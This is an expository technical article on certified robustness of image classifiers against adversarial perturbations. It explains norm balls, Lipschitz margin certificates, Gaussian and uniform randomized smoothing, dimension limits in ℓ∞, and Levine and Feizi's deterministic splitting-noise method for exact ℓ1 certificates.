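# Deterministic certified robustness in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms: splitting noise, orthogonal layers and distance networks

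## What a robustness certificate guarantees, and how the norm changes it

A machine-learning classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into classes. A certifiably robust classifier returns a distance with each prediction, and a mathematical proof guarantees that no change to the input smaller than that distance can alter the prediction, even a change that no attacker has yet tried.

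The need for such proofs arose from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that image networks fail on altered photographs that a person cannot tell from the originals. Many defences followed, but most did not last. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a defence would typically withstand existing attacks, then fail against a stronger or merely better-tuned one. A certificate proves that a prediction cannot change within a stated distance of the input, so no later attack that stays within that distance can change it.

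Randomized smoothing is a popular way to certify large networks. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and computes the certificate from each class's estimated share of the votes, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. Deterministic methods give guarantees that hold with certainty. One such method, splitting noise, replaces random sampling with a finite list of noise values. Others use orthogonal layers, which preserve the length of the vectors passing through them, or neurons that compute distances. Each method suits a different norm for measuring the size of a change to the input.

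### Norm balls and certified accuracy

A norm turns a change with many components into a single number. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute sizes of the components. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares, and the ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single component. All three belong to one family,

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δ_d|ᵖ)^(1/p),

with ℓ∞ as the limit for large p. A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a given distance of a point. In two dimensions it is a diamond for ℓ1, a disc for ℓ2 and a square for ℓ∞.

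The standard test case is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. Raising one number by 0.5 is a change of size 0.5 in all three norms. Raising every number by one step, which nobody would notice, is a change of size 0.004 in ℓ∞, 0.22 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1.

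The certified radius is the distance that a certificate covers, in a stated norm. Clean accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on unperturbed test inputs. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the classifier both gets right and certifies at r. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses this definition for ℓ2. For a deterministic method, certified accuracy at radius zero equals clean accuracy, and it cannot rise as r grows.

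Certified accuracy requires a prediction to be correct as well as certified, because a certificate shows only that the prediction is stable. If a network confidently classifies a frog as a bird, the certificate guarantees that it will do the same throughout the norm ball. Test labels make it possible to exclude such cases, but someone using the classifier on a new photograph has no label to check against.

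Certified accuracy is also a lower bound on true robust accuracy, because a network may resist every change within a radius even if nobody can prove it. Accuracy under the best known attack gives an upper bound. Finding the exact value is computationally hard. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that complete verification is NP-complete for networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

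### The margin rule

A classifier usually computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. Whether a given margin is safe depends on how fast the scores can move as the input moves, and the Lipschitz constant measures exactly that. A function f is L-Lipschitz in a given norm if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

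for every pair of inputs x and x′, and its Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which this holds. The output of a 1-Lipschitz function never moves further than its input does.

Suppose each class score is c-Lipschitz. An input change of size r can lower the top score by at most cr and raise any other score by at most cr, so the margin between the top score and the runner-up shrinks by at most 2cr. The prediction therefore stays the same for every r below margin/(2c).

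Often the known constant belongs to the whole vector of scores instead. If that vector is L-Lipschitz, with ℓp distances for both input and output, the certified radius is

(2^(1/p) / 2) × margin / L.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, prove this by finding the smallest movement of the scores that could make another class tie with the top class. If the gap between their two scores is m, the top score must fall by some amount u and the other rise by some amount v, with u + v at least m. Changes in the remaining scores can only add to the movement, so the score vector moves by at least (uᵖ + vᵖ)^(1/p). This bound is smallest when u = v = m/2, where it equals 2^(1/p) · m/2. An input change of size r moves the score vector by at most Lr, so any change that alters the prediction must have size at least 2^(1/p) · m/(2L), and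 m is never less than the margin.

With L = 1 the radius is the full margin in ℓ1, margin/√2 in ℓ2 and margin/2 in ℓ∞. In ℓ∞ the two versions of the rule give the same radius, because a vector is L-Lipschitz in that norm exactly when each of its entries is. In ℓ2 the vector version gives a radius 41% larger than the other version for the same constant, because it prevents two scores from both changing by the full amount. Zhang and colleagues also show that nobody can improve the formula without knowing more about the network than its Lipschitz constant.

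Suppose a network gives a photograph the scores 2.1 for cat, 1.3 for dog and −0.4 for truck. The margin is 0.8. If the score vector is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2, the certified radius is 0.8/√2, or about 0.57. In the worst case, a perturbation of that size lowers the cat score to 1.7 and raises the dog score to 1.7. This moves the score vector by √(0.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.57, the most the Lipschitz bound allows. Truck scores 2.5 below cat, so it cannot overtake cat within a radius of about 1.77. If the score vector were 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ instead, the same scores would certify an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. If the photograph actually shows a truck, these certificates are still valid, but they don't count towards certified accuracy because the prediction is wrong.

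Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) gave the ℓ2 rule early on in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, along with a finer variant for networks that end in a fully connected layer. The variant bounds the Lipschitz constant of all the layers before the last, then multiplies it by the ℓ2 norm of the difference between the weight vectors of the predicted class and a competing class. This bounds how fast the gap between the two scores can shrink. The bound can differ for each competing class, so the class with the second-highest score does not always limit the radius.

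A margin alone doesn't measure robustness. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant by ten, so the radius doesn't change. Brau and colleagues plot an example for one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56, a 56-layer network, has a margin of 10.2 at that image, but the margin falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of about 0.24 around the same image.

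### Why ordinary networks yield no useful radius

Every network made of standard linear layers and activations has some Lipschitz constant, and an upper bound on it is easy to get. If g is L₁-Lipschitz and h is L₂-Lipschitz, then

‖h(g(x)) − h(g(x′))‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L₂L₁ · ‖x − x′‖,

so the constants of composed layers multiply. The review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, derives the bound this way. In ℓ2 the constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix stretches any vector, and ReLU contributes a factor of 1. The bound for a whole network is then the product of the spectral norms. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, call it arguably the most popular bound for large networks, and warn that it can be far too conservative.

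The product can be a loose bound because it assumes that every layer stretches the same perturbation by its maximum factor. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has spectral norm 3, so the product is 9, yet together they multiply both coordinates by 1.5. The bound is six times too large, and with ten such pairs in a row it is about 60 million times too large. Activations loosen the bound further, because it holds for any 1-Lipschitz activation and doesn't account for ReLU switching neurons off.

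Measurements on real networks support this. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) first tested a toy classifier on two-dimensional points and estimated its true constant by sampling a million inputs. The estimate was 144, and the product bound was 389. The steepest slope at any training point, which is a lower bound on the constant, was 136. A gap of less than a factor of three would be tolerable. But for ResNet50, a 50-layer network, on the large photograph collection ImageNet, the product exceeded the lower bound by about 40 orders of magnitude, and it was already around 10²⁷ before training. The true constant lies between the two bounds, but the certificate has to divide the margin by the upper one, so the certified radius is too small to be useful for any plausible margin.

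Tsuzuku and colleagues measured why the bound was loose on a small network with no special training. Their computed bound was about 39.9 times the estimated global Lipschitz constant. Using one global constant instead of a local one for each image loosened the bound by only a further factor of about 1.13. At least in that network, most of the looseness came from multiplying the layers' bounds together rather than from using a bound that holds everywhere.

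Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization, gives much tighter estimates of the Lipschitz constant by using the fact that the slope of ReLU stays between 0 and 1, but Syed and Hu describe severe difficulties in scaling it to deep and wide networks. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard. Brau and colleagues observe that even the exact constant would only partly help, because ordinary training does nothing to push the decision boundary away from the inputs.

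The solution is to control the Lipschitz constant during design or training. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, the product of the layer bounds is 1 at any depth, and computing a certificate takes one pass through the network, a subtraction and a division. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, keep ordinary layers but include the product bound in the training objective, so that the network learns weights for which the bound is useful. They use the ℓ2 norm and report that the analogous bound is loose in ℓ∞.

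### Converting a radius from one norm to another

A certificate in one norm always implies some certificate in the others. For any change δ with d components,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁, while ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖₂ and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

The first chain holds with equality when the change is concentrated in one component, and the other two hold with equality when it is spread evenly over all components. Converting a radius to another norm means finding the largest ball in that norm that fits inside the certified ball. On CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.4.

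| Certificate held | Implied ℓ1 radius | Implied ℓ2 radius | Implied ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 radius 4 | 4 | 0.072 | 0.33/255 |
| ℓ2 radius 36/255 (0.141) | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.65/255 |
| ℓ∞ radius 8/255 (0.031) | 0.031 | 0.031 | 8/255 |

An ℓ1 radius of 4 covers switching nearly four colour values from black to full brightness, but it guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only about 0.07. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.141, does not cover raising every colour value by a single step. It also guarantees an ℓ1 radius of 0.141, but this is small compared with 4, and ℓ1 distances tend to be much larger than ℓ2 distances for the same visible change.

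The common ℓ2 benchmark radius of 36/255 comes from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*. Wong, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) wanted an ℓ2 ball with roughly the volume of an ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255, and used the approximation ε₂ = √(d/π) · ε∞. This gives 36/255 if d is the number of pixels, 1,024, and about 63/255 if d is the number of colour values, 3,072.

Balls of equal volume in different norms are not interchangeable, because they can contain different points. A circle and a square of equal area, centred on the same point, share about 91% of that area, but Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2019) argue in *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* that the fraction shared by ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls of equal volume shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows. For CIFAR-10 they give a bound of one part in 10⁵⁷⁸, but they take the mean square of a uniform coordinate on [−1,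 1] to be 2/3 when it is 1/3. With the correct value, Hoeffding's inequality still puts the overlap below one part in 10²⁵. In their experiments, none of the ℓ2 attacks they generated by gradient steps on CIFAR-10 fell inside the ℓ∞ ball of equal volume.

Converting an ℓ2 certificate to ℓ∞ sometimes works well. Salman and colleagues divided the ℓ2 radius of 0.435 certified by their smoothed classifiers by √3,072 to get an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. At that radius they certified 68.2% of CIFAR-10 test images (with high probability), more than the methods designed for ℓ∞ that they compared against. The advantage depends on the radius being small. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of about 1.74, and at 1.75 their best certified accuracy was 25%.

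Holding two certificates at once helps less than one might hope. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, derive the exact ℓp radius that follows from an ℓ1 radius ε₁ and an ℓ∞ radius ε∞ together, when neither ball contains the other:

(ε∞ᵖ + (ε₁ − ε∞)ᵖ / (d − 1)^(p−1))^(1/p).

For ε₁ = 4 and ε∞ = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this gives an ℓ2 radius of 0.078, against 0.072 from the ℓ1 certificate alone. If the classifier is affine (linear plus a constant) over the whole region, the guarantee extends to the convex hull of the two balls, and Croce and Hein's second formula gives a radius of about 0.35. They therefore trained ReLU networks to have wide affine regions around the training images, and obtained the first networks with non-trivial guarantees for every p ≥ 1. They also found that networks certified for a single norm had no useful guarantee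 in the others.

The same factor of 55.4 appears inside the network, which is why each norm needs its own construction. The Lipschitz constant of a weight matrix is its largest singular value in ℓ2, its largest absolute row sum in ℓ∞ and its largest absolute column sum in ℓ1. An orthogonal matrix acting on 3,072 values has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in ℓ2, but if all the entries in one of its rows have equal magnitude, the absolute sum of that row is √3,072, and the layer can magnify an ℓ∞ change about 55 times.

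## Randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise

Randomized smoothing certifies predictions without controlling the Lipschitz constant of the base classifier, the network whose predictions are counted as votes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the version that became the standard point of comparison for later work. Earlier papers had proved guarantees for the same Gaussian noise, but with smaller radii.

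### From votes to a radius

The smoothed classifier g adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every number in the input x. It predicts the class that the base classifier f would return most often over all possible draws of the noise:

g(x) = the class c that maximizes P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Let pA be the probability of the top class and pB that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the prediction cannot change within the ℓ2 radius

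R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. If σ is 0.5 and the base classifier predicts "frog" 90% of the time and "bird" 5% of the time, the radius is 0.73. Without a separate estimate of the runner-up's probability pB, one can substitute its upper bound, 1 − pA. The formula then becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(pA), which gives 0.64 in the example. Implementations normally use this one-sided form.

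The proof looks for the worst base classifier that fits the observed votes. When an attacker moves the input by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The region that f assigns to the top class holds a share pA of the old cloud, and the worst such region holds as little as possible of the new one. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about hypothesis tests, this region consists of the points where the new cloud is least dense relative to the old. For two Gaussians of equal width that ratio depends only on the position along δ, so the worst region is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. The centre of the cloud moves ‖δ‖₂ towards it, and the top class keeps a share of

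Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

Similarly, the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). The two bounds are equal when ‖δ‖₂ = R. A base classifier with these flat boundaries could exist, so nobody can prove a larger radius from pA and pB alone.

This is also a Lipschitz certificate. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the shares above shows that each class's transformed share changes by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ, so it is 1/σ-Lipschitz in ℓ2. The margin rule for separate class scores, margin/(2c) with c = 1/σ, then gives R exactly. Salman and colleagues prove the Lipschitz property at σ = 1 for any function with values between 0 and 1, and *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) states it for general σ. The base classifier can be arbitrarily steep, because the smoothness comes entirely from averaging over the noise.

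Salman and colleagues also show that the raw vote share is √(2/π)-Lipschitz at σ = 1. A margin between vote shares never exceeds 1, so this constant certifies a radius of at most about 0.63σ. With Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1, the radius can instead grow without limit as the vote approaches unanimity.

### What sampling costs

Everything so far holds with certainty if pA is known, but nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure classifies 100 noisy copies of the input and takes the most frequent class as its candidate. It then classifies 100,000 fresh copies and counts how many receive that class. From this count, a binomial confidence bound gives a lower bound on pA that holds with probability at least 1 − α, where the failure probability α is 0.001. If the lower bound exceeds one half, the procedure returns the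 class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise it abstains.

pA can be below 1 even when the vote is unanimous. If the true share were p, all n copies would agree with probability pⁿ, so the lower bound is the p for which pⁿ = α, or α^(1/n). With α = 0.001 and 100,000 copies, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81σ. The table gives the radius for other sample sizes at the same α.

| Noisy copies | Radius if all votes agree | Radius if 99% agree |
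|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 1.35σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.98σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 2.21σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 2.29σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.31σ |

If pA were known to be exactly 99%, the certified radius would be 2.33σ, so estimating pA from 100,000 copies barely reduces the radius. Sampling reduces it most on the easiest inputs, where even a unanimous vote needs about 218,000 copies to certify 4σ and 24 million to certify 5σ. A larger σ increases the largest radius that a given number of copies can certify, but it makes the noisy copies harder to classify. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1, even though Cohen and colleagues trained each base classifier on images with the same level of noise.

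Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card, so the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would take about 42 hours. Lowering the failure probability α reduces the certified radius only slightly. With α at one in a million, a unanimous vote of 100,000 samples still certifies a radius of 3.64σ. But no finite sample brings α to zero, and at α = 0.001, up to ten of 10,000 certificates could be wrong on average. Brau and colleagues name the computation and the probabilistic guarantee as the two main obstacles to using smoothing.

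Prediction without a certificate needs far fewer noisy copies. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image. The procedure abstains when the leading class's advantage over the runner-up could be due to chance. This happened on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. The certificate applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, not the vote over a finite number of noisy copies. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot change the ideal prediction, but can make the procedure abstain by pushing the vote close to a tie.

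### Inputs without a majority

The one-sided form gives no radius when the top class has at most half the vote, because Φ⁻¹ is then zero or negative. Suppose "frog" gets 45% and no other class gets more than 10%. The two-class form certifies 0.58σ, but the one-sided form treats the other 55% as a single class. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out this difference. The loss is accepted because the one-sided form is statistically simpler, whereas a valid two-class procedure would have to pick the top class and bound both probabilities at once. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) observe in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* that many earlier papers state the two-class form but implement the one-sided one.

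Such inputs are common when the noise is strong. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports no certificate for the median CIFAR-10 image at σ = 1, because the correct class received less than half the vote.

### The dimension barrier in ℓ∞

A Gaussian certificate covers an ℓ2 ball, so to certify an ℓ∞ radius, the ball must reach the corners of the ℓ∞ cube. For a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the corners are at the ℓ2 distance of 1.74 given earlier. Since 100,000 noisy copies certify at most 3.81σ, σ must be at least 0.46, or about 116 brightness steps, to guard against a change of 8. With σ = 0.25, the certificate would need a unanimous vote of about four trillion copies, which would take nearly 19 years of computing per image at the speed above. ImageNet inputs have 150,528 values, so for the same ℓ∞ radius the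 corners are at an ℓ2 distance of 12.2 and σ must be at least 3.2, more than three times the full brightness range.

Even the much smaller radius of 2/255 is hard to certify. With σ = 0.12, the certificate fails if more than three of the 100,000 votes go to other classes.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions might suit other norms. Uniform noise does work well for ℓ1, but papers from 2020 showed that for ℓ∞, no noise distribution can do much better than the Gaussian as the dimension grows.

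Kumar and colleagues assume that every coordinate receives independent noise from the same symmetric distribution, and that the certificate uses only the top two vote shares, p₁ and p₂. They consider a base classifier that looks only at the sum of all the input values. The noise in that sum has standard deviation σ√d, because independent errors partly cancel. An attacker who raises every value by ε moves the sum by εd, with no cancellation. A change of a few times σ/√d per value is therefore enough to overwhelm the noise. Their bound for ℓ∞, valid when p₁ is at least one half, is

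r ≤ σ/(2√2 · √d) · (1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂).

For CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, this allows a radius of at most 8.1/255, while Gaussian noise certifies 2.7/255. Another distribution could therefore certify a radius at most about three times as large. In their experiments, the shape of the noise had almost no effect on p₁ at a fixed variance, so changing it did not make the noisy images noticeably easier to classify.

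Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption of independence. They require one noise distribution for all inputs, and a guarantee that holds for every base classifier whenever the gap between the top two vote shares exceeds some γ. Under these conditions a permitted shift of the input must be hard to detect from a noisy copy, since otherwise a base classifier that detects it would break the guarantee. Hiding a shift takes noise about as wide as the shift is long. The cube has at least d/2 mutually perpendicular directions in which an attacker can move a distance of order ε√d, and the noise must be that wide in all of them. The average variance per coordinate is therefore at least

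ε²d(1 − γ)/(800γ²).

The standard deviation must grow like √d, as it does for Gaussian noise. But the constant, which Blum and colleagues did not try to optimize, makes the bound weak for small images. For a radius of 8/255 and γ = 0.5, the bound requires a standard deviation of only 0.09 on CIFAR-10, which would not ruin a classifier, and 0.61 on ImageNet.

Yang and colleagues object that a lower bound on the noise is only indirect evidence, because it doesn't show that the smoothed classifier becomes useless. Their own theorem covers any smoothing scheme, even one that chooses a different noise distribution for every input. It asks for two properties:

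- **Robustness:** if a class has a share of at least 1/2 + s at some input, it keeps at least half the vote everywhere within distance ε.
- **Accuracy:** for any two inputs at least distance 1 apart, some base classifier has vote shares that differ by at least ℓ between them.

If s/ℓ is below a universal constant, ε can be at most of order 1/√d in ℓ∞. In ℓ1 and ℓ2, the limit is a constant that does not depend on the dimension d.

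The proof treats smoothing as a map from inputs to noise distributions that must send close inputs to similar distributions and distant inputs to distinguishable ones. The cotype constant limits how well such a map can preserve distances. It compares the length of a sum of vectors with random signs to the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. The factor √d comes from d vectors that each change a different coordinate by 1. In ℓ∞, any signed sum of them has length 1, while the square root of the sum of their squared lengths is √d.

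The accuracy condition applies to every pair of images at ℓ∞ distance 1, including pairs that differ in a single colour value. Yang and colleagues call it very mild because any base classifier may be used to distinguish the images. But an image classifier doesn't need to tell apart two images that differ in one colour value, so a scheme could fail the condition and still classify photographs well.

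### Results that qualify the barrier

Higher resolution alone need not shrink the ℓ∞ radius. Cohen and colleagues point out that averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so an image with four times as many pixels can tolerate twice the σ. Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64 pixels a side, doubled σ from 0.12 to 0.24, and found similar curves of certified accuracy against ℓ∞ radius. Kumar and colleagues kept σ at 0.12 and found larger ℓ∞ certificates on full-size images than on shrunken copies, because the base classifier became more accurate. But when they compared different tasks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the median ℓ∞ radius fell by almost the factor of seven that 1/√d scaling gives. ImageNet's extra pixels carry detail that its harder task needs, so a classifier cannot simply average them.

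Kumar and colleagues recommended noise that adapts to the input, but the theorem of Yang and colleagues also applies to such noise. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) found that if the Gaussian noise levels at two inputs differ by a fixed ratio, then in high enough dimension the votes at one input certify nothing about the other. The length of a Gaussian noise vector is nearly always close to σ√d, so a base classifier could tell the two noise levels apart by length and vote differently for each.

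Reducing the dimension looks more promising. Blum and colleagues suggested this, and *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) does this by smoothing in a low-dimensional space that leaves out statistically insignificant features of the data.

The barrier results all either restrict the certificate to the vote shares under one kind of noise or require it to hold for every base classifier, so another approach is to use more information. Yang and colleagues cite a method that computes many other statistics of the base classifier, but it takes about 100 times as much computation. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) also argues for certificates that use more information. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) adds votes under a second noise distribution, which the survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of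 Scalability* (2023) describes as a possible way around the barrier. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* instead uses a known Lipschitz bound on the base classifier, and proves that the resulting radius is never smaller than the one without it. This requires controlling the network's Lipschitz constant, which plain smoothing avoids.

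## Splitting noise: exact ℓ1 certificates by finite voting

The limit on smoothing in ℓ∞ gets worse as the number of input values grows, but the corresponding limit in ℓ1 stays constant. Smoothing can therefore certify useful ℓ1 radii even for large images. Uniform noise works better for this than Gaussian noise, and splitting noise, a variant of uniform noise, works better still. Splitting noise also needs at most a few thousand votes in practice, so a computer can count them all and the certificate holds with certainty.

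### Uniform additive noise

Uniform smoothing adds an independent random number between −λ and λ to each input value. Let f(x) be 1 if the base classifier assigns x to a given class and 0 otherwise. The smoothed score of that class is its expected share of the votes,

p(x) = E[f(x + ε)], with each εᵢ ~ U(−λ, λ).

This score is 1/(2λ)-Lipschitz in ℓ1. Lee and colleagues published a form of this result in 2019, without experiments. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, prove it by comparing two cubes. The noisy copies of x fill a cube of side 2λ centred on x, and the copies of x′ = x + δ fill an equal cube centred on x′. Where the cubes overlap, the two clouds are equally dense, so that region contributes the same amount to both scores. The overlap is a box with sides 2λ − |δᵢ|. The scores can therefore differ by at most the share of one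 cube that lies outside the box:

1 − ∏(1 − |δᵢ|/(2λ)) ≤ Σ|δᵢ|/(2λ) = ‖δ‖₁/(2λ).

If the cubes do not overlap at all, the right-hand side is at least 1 and the bound holds trivially.

The margin rule with c = 1/(2λ) gives a certified ℓ1 radius of λ(pA − pB), where pA and pB are the vote shares of the top class and the runner-up. The one-sided form, which replaces pB with 1 − pA, is 2λ(pA − 1/2). Both use the raw vote shares, without the Φ⁻¹ of the Gaussian formula. Even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only λ, so λ must exceed any radius one hopes to certify.

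Yang and colleagues explain why a cube is a good shape for the noise. Suppose the noise is uniform over a region of volume 1. A small shift pushes part of the region outside its old position, and an attacker can change at most that share of the votes. For a short shift, the share equals the length of the shift times the size of the region's shadow in that direction. The worst shifts in ℓ1 change a single input value, so the best region has small shadows along the coordinate axes. A square of area 1 with sides parallel to the axes has a shadow of width 1, while a disc of the same area has one of width 1.13. In high dimension, the size of the shadow of a ball of volume 1 approaches 1.65. Yang and colleagues prove that no region of the same volume does better than the cube. Their theorem extends to non-uniform noise whose density is constant on nested cubes, but only for inputs whose top class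 has barely more than half the vote.

The experiments agree with the theory. With 100,000 noisy copies per image, uniform noise certified 18% of CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ1 radius of 4, compared with 3% for Laplace noise, the previous best method. On ImageNet, uniform noise certified 25% and Laplace noise 14%. Other distributions with cubic level sets only matched uniform noise.

### Splitting instead of adding

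Levine and Feizi keep the Lipschitz constant but change the way in which noise acts on the image. They assume that every input value lies between 0 and 1, and for each value xᵢ they draw a split point sᵢ uniformly between 0 and 2λ. Take first the case where λ is at least 0.5. If sᵢ is below 1, it cuts the range from 0 to 1 into two pieces, and the method replaces xᵢ with the midpoint of the piece that contains it. If sᵢ is 1 or more, the range stays whole and xᵢ becomes 0.5, whatever it was before. As a formula,

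x̃ᵢ = (min(sᵢ, 1) + 1[xᵢ > sᵢ]) / 2,

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With a split at 0.3, for example, every value up to 0.3 becomes 0.15 and every higher value becomes 0.65. The new value reveals where the split was and on which side of it the old value lay, but nothing else about the old value.

When λ is below 0.5, the method also cuts the range at sᵢ + 2λ, sᵢ + 4λ and so on. The proof then has more cases, but the constant stays the same.

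For the main case, the proof compares two inputs x and x′ = x + δ under the same split points. The replacements for xᵢ and x′ᵢ differ only if sᵢ falls between the two values, which happens with probability |δᵢ|/(2λ). By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. The two noisy images therefore differ anywhere at all with probability at most

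Σ|δᵢ|/(2λ) = ‖δ‖₁/(2λ).

If the noisy images are identical, the base classifier gives both the same vote. If they differ, the two values of f differ by at most 1. The expected votes p(x) and p(x′) therefore differ by at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ), so p is 1/(2λ)-Lipschitz in ℓ1.

The union bound does not require independent events, so the split points of different input values may depend on one another in any way, as long as each is uniform on its own. One split point may even determine all the others. The proof for additive noise requires independent noise values, because otherwise the noisy copies do not fill a cube evenly.

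The constant 1/(2λ) is the smallest possible without restricting the base classifier. For example, if λ is at least 0.5 and the base classifier only checks whether the first noisy value exceeds 0.5, raising the first input value from 0 to 1 raises the score by exactly 1/(2λ), no matter how the split points depend on one another.

### Counting every vote

Digital images store each value as one of the levels 0, 1/q, 2/q, ..., 1, with q = 255 for ordinary image files. Levine and Feizi place the split points halfway between levels and choose λ so that 2λq is a whole number. Each split point then has 2λq equally likely positions. Changing a value by k levels crosses k of these positions, so the probability of a different replacement is k/(2λq), which again equals |δᵢ|/(2λ).

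If the d split points were independent, an exact score would require (2λq)ᵈ runs of the base classifier. For CIFAR-10 at the strongest noise that Levine and Feizi tested, this number has more than 10,000 digits. They avoid it by making all the split points depend on a single number:

sᵢ = (s_base + vᵢ) mod 2λ.

The offsets vᵢ are fixed before training, one for each input value. At test time only s_base varies, and it takes each of the 2λq positions once. Each sᵢ then also takes every position once, so it is uniform, as the proof requires. The classifier runs 2λq times, and the resulting vote shares are exact.

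Levine and Feizi call the random version SSN (smoothing with splitting noise) and the exact version DSSN. DSSN computes every class's exact share, so it can use the larger radius λ(pA − pB) without statistical correction.

The number of votes depends on λ and q but not on the size of the image. Earlier deterministic versions of smoothing were either limited to particular attacks or classifiers, or slow in high dimensions. Levine and Feizi list methods for attacks that corrupt only part of the data, such as a patch of an image, and methods that work only for simple base classifiers, such as nearest-neighbour or linear models. A method by Kao and colleagues gave deterministic ℓ2 certificates, but its running time grew exponentially with the dimension. To make it practical, they had to control the Lipschitz constant of the first several layers by other means and smooth only in a low-dimensional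 space.

As a small example of the vote, let q be 4, so that an input value can be 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, and let 2λ be 5/4. There are then five split positions, and the table gives the replacements for input values of 1/4 and 1/2.

| Split point | Replacement for 1/4 | Replacement for 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 9/16 | 9/16 |
| 3/8 | 3/16 | 11/16 |
| 5/8 | 5/16 | 5/16 |
| 7/8 | 7/16 | 7/16 |
| 9/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

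Raising the value from 1/4 to 1/2 crosses only the split at 3/8, so one of the five replacements changes. In an image with many values, this change affects exactly one of the five noisy images, and the offsets determine which one. The base classifier may or may not vote differently on that image, so a one-level change alters at most one vote.

If all five votes agree, the certified radius is λ, or 0.625. Changes come in steps of 0.25, so the radius covers two of them. A total change of 0.5 alters at most two votes and leaves a majority of three to two, while a change of 0.75 can alter three votes and reverse the result. This holds whether the steps fall on one value or several. If the vote is four to one, the radius is 0.375, which covers one step. If it is three to two, the radius is 0.125, which is less than one step, so it covers no change.

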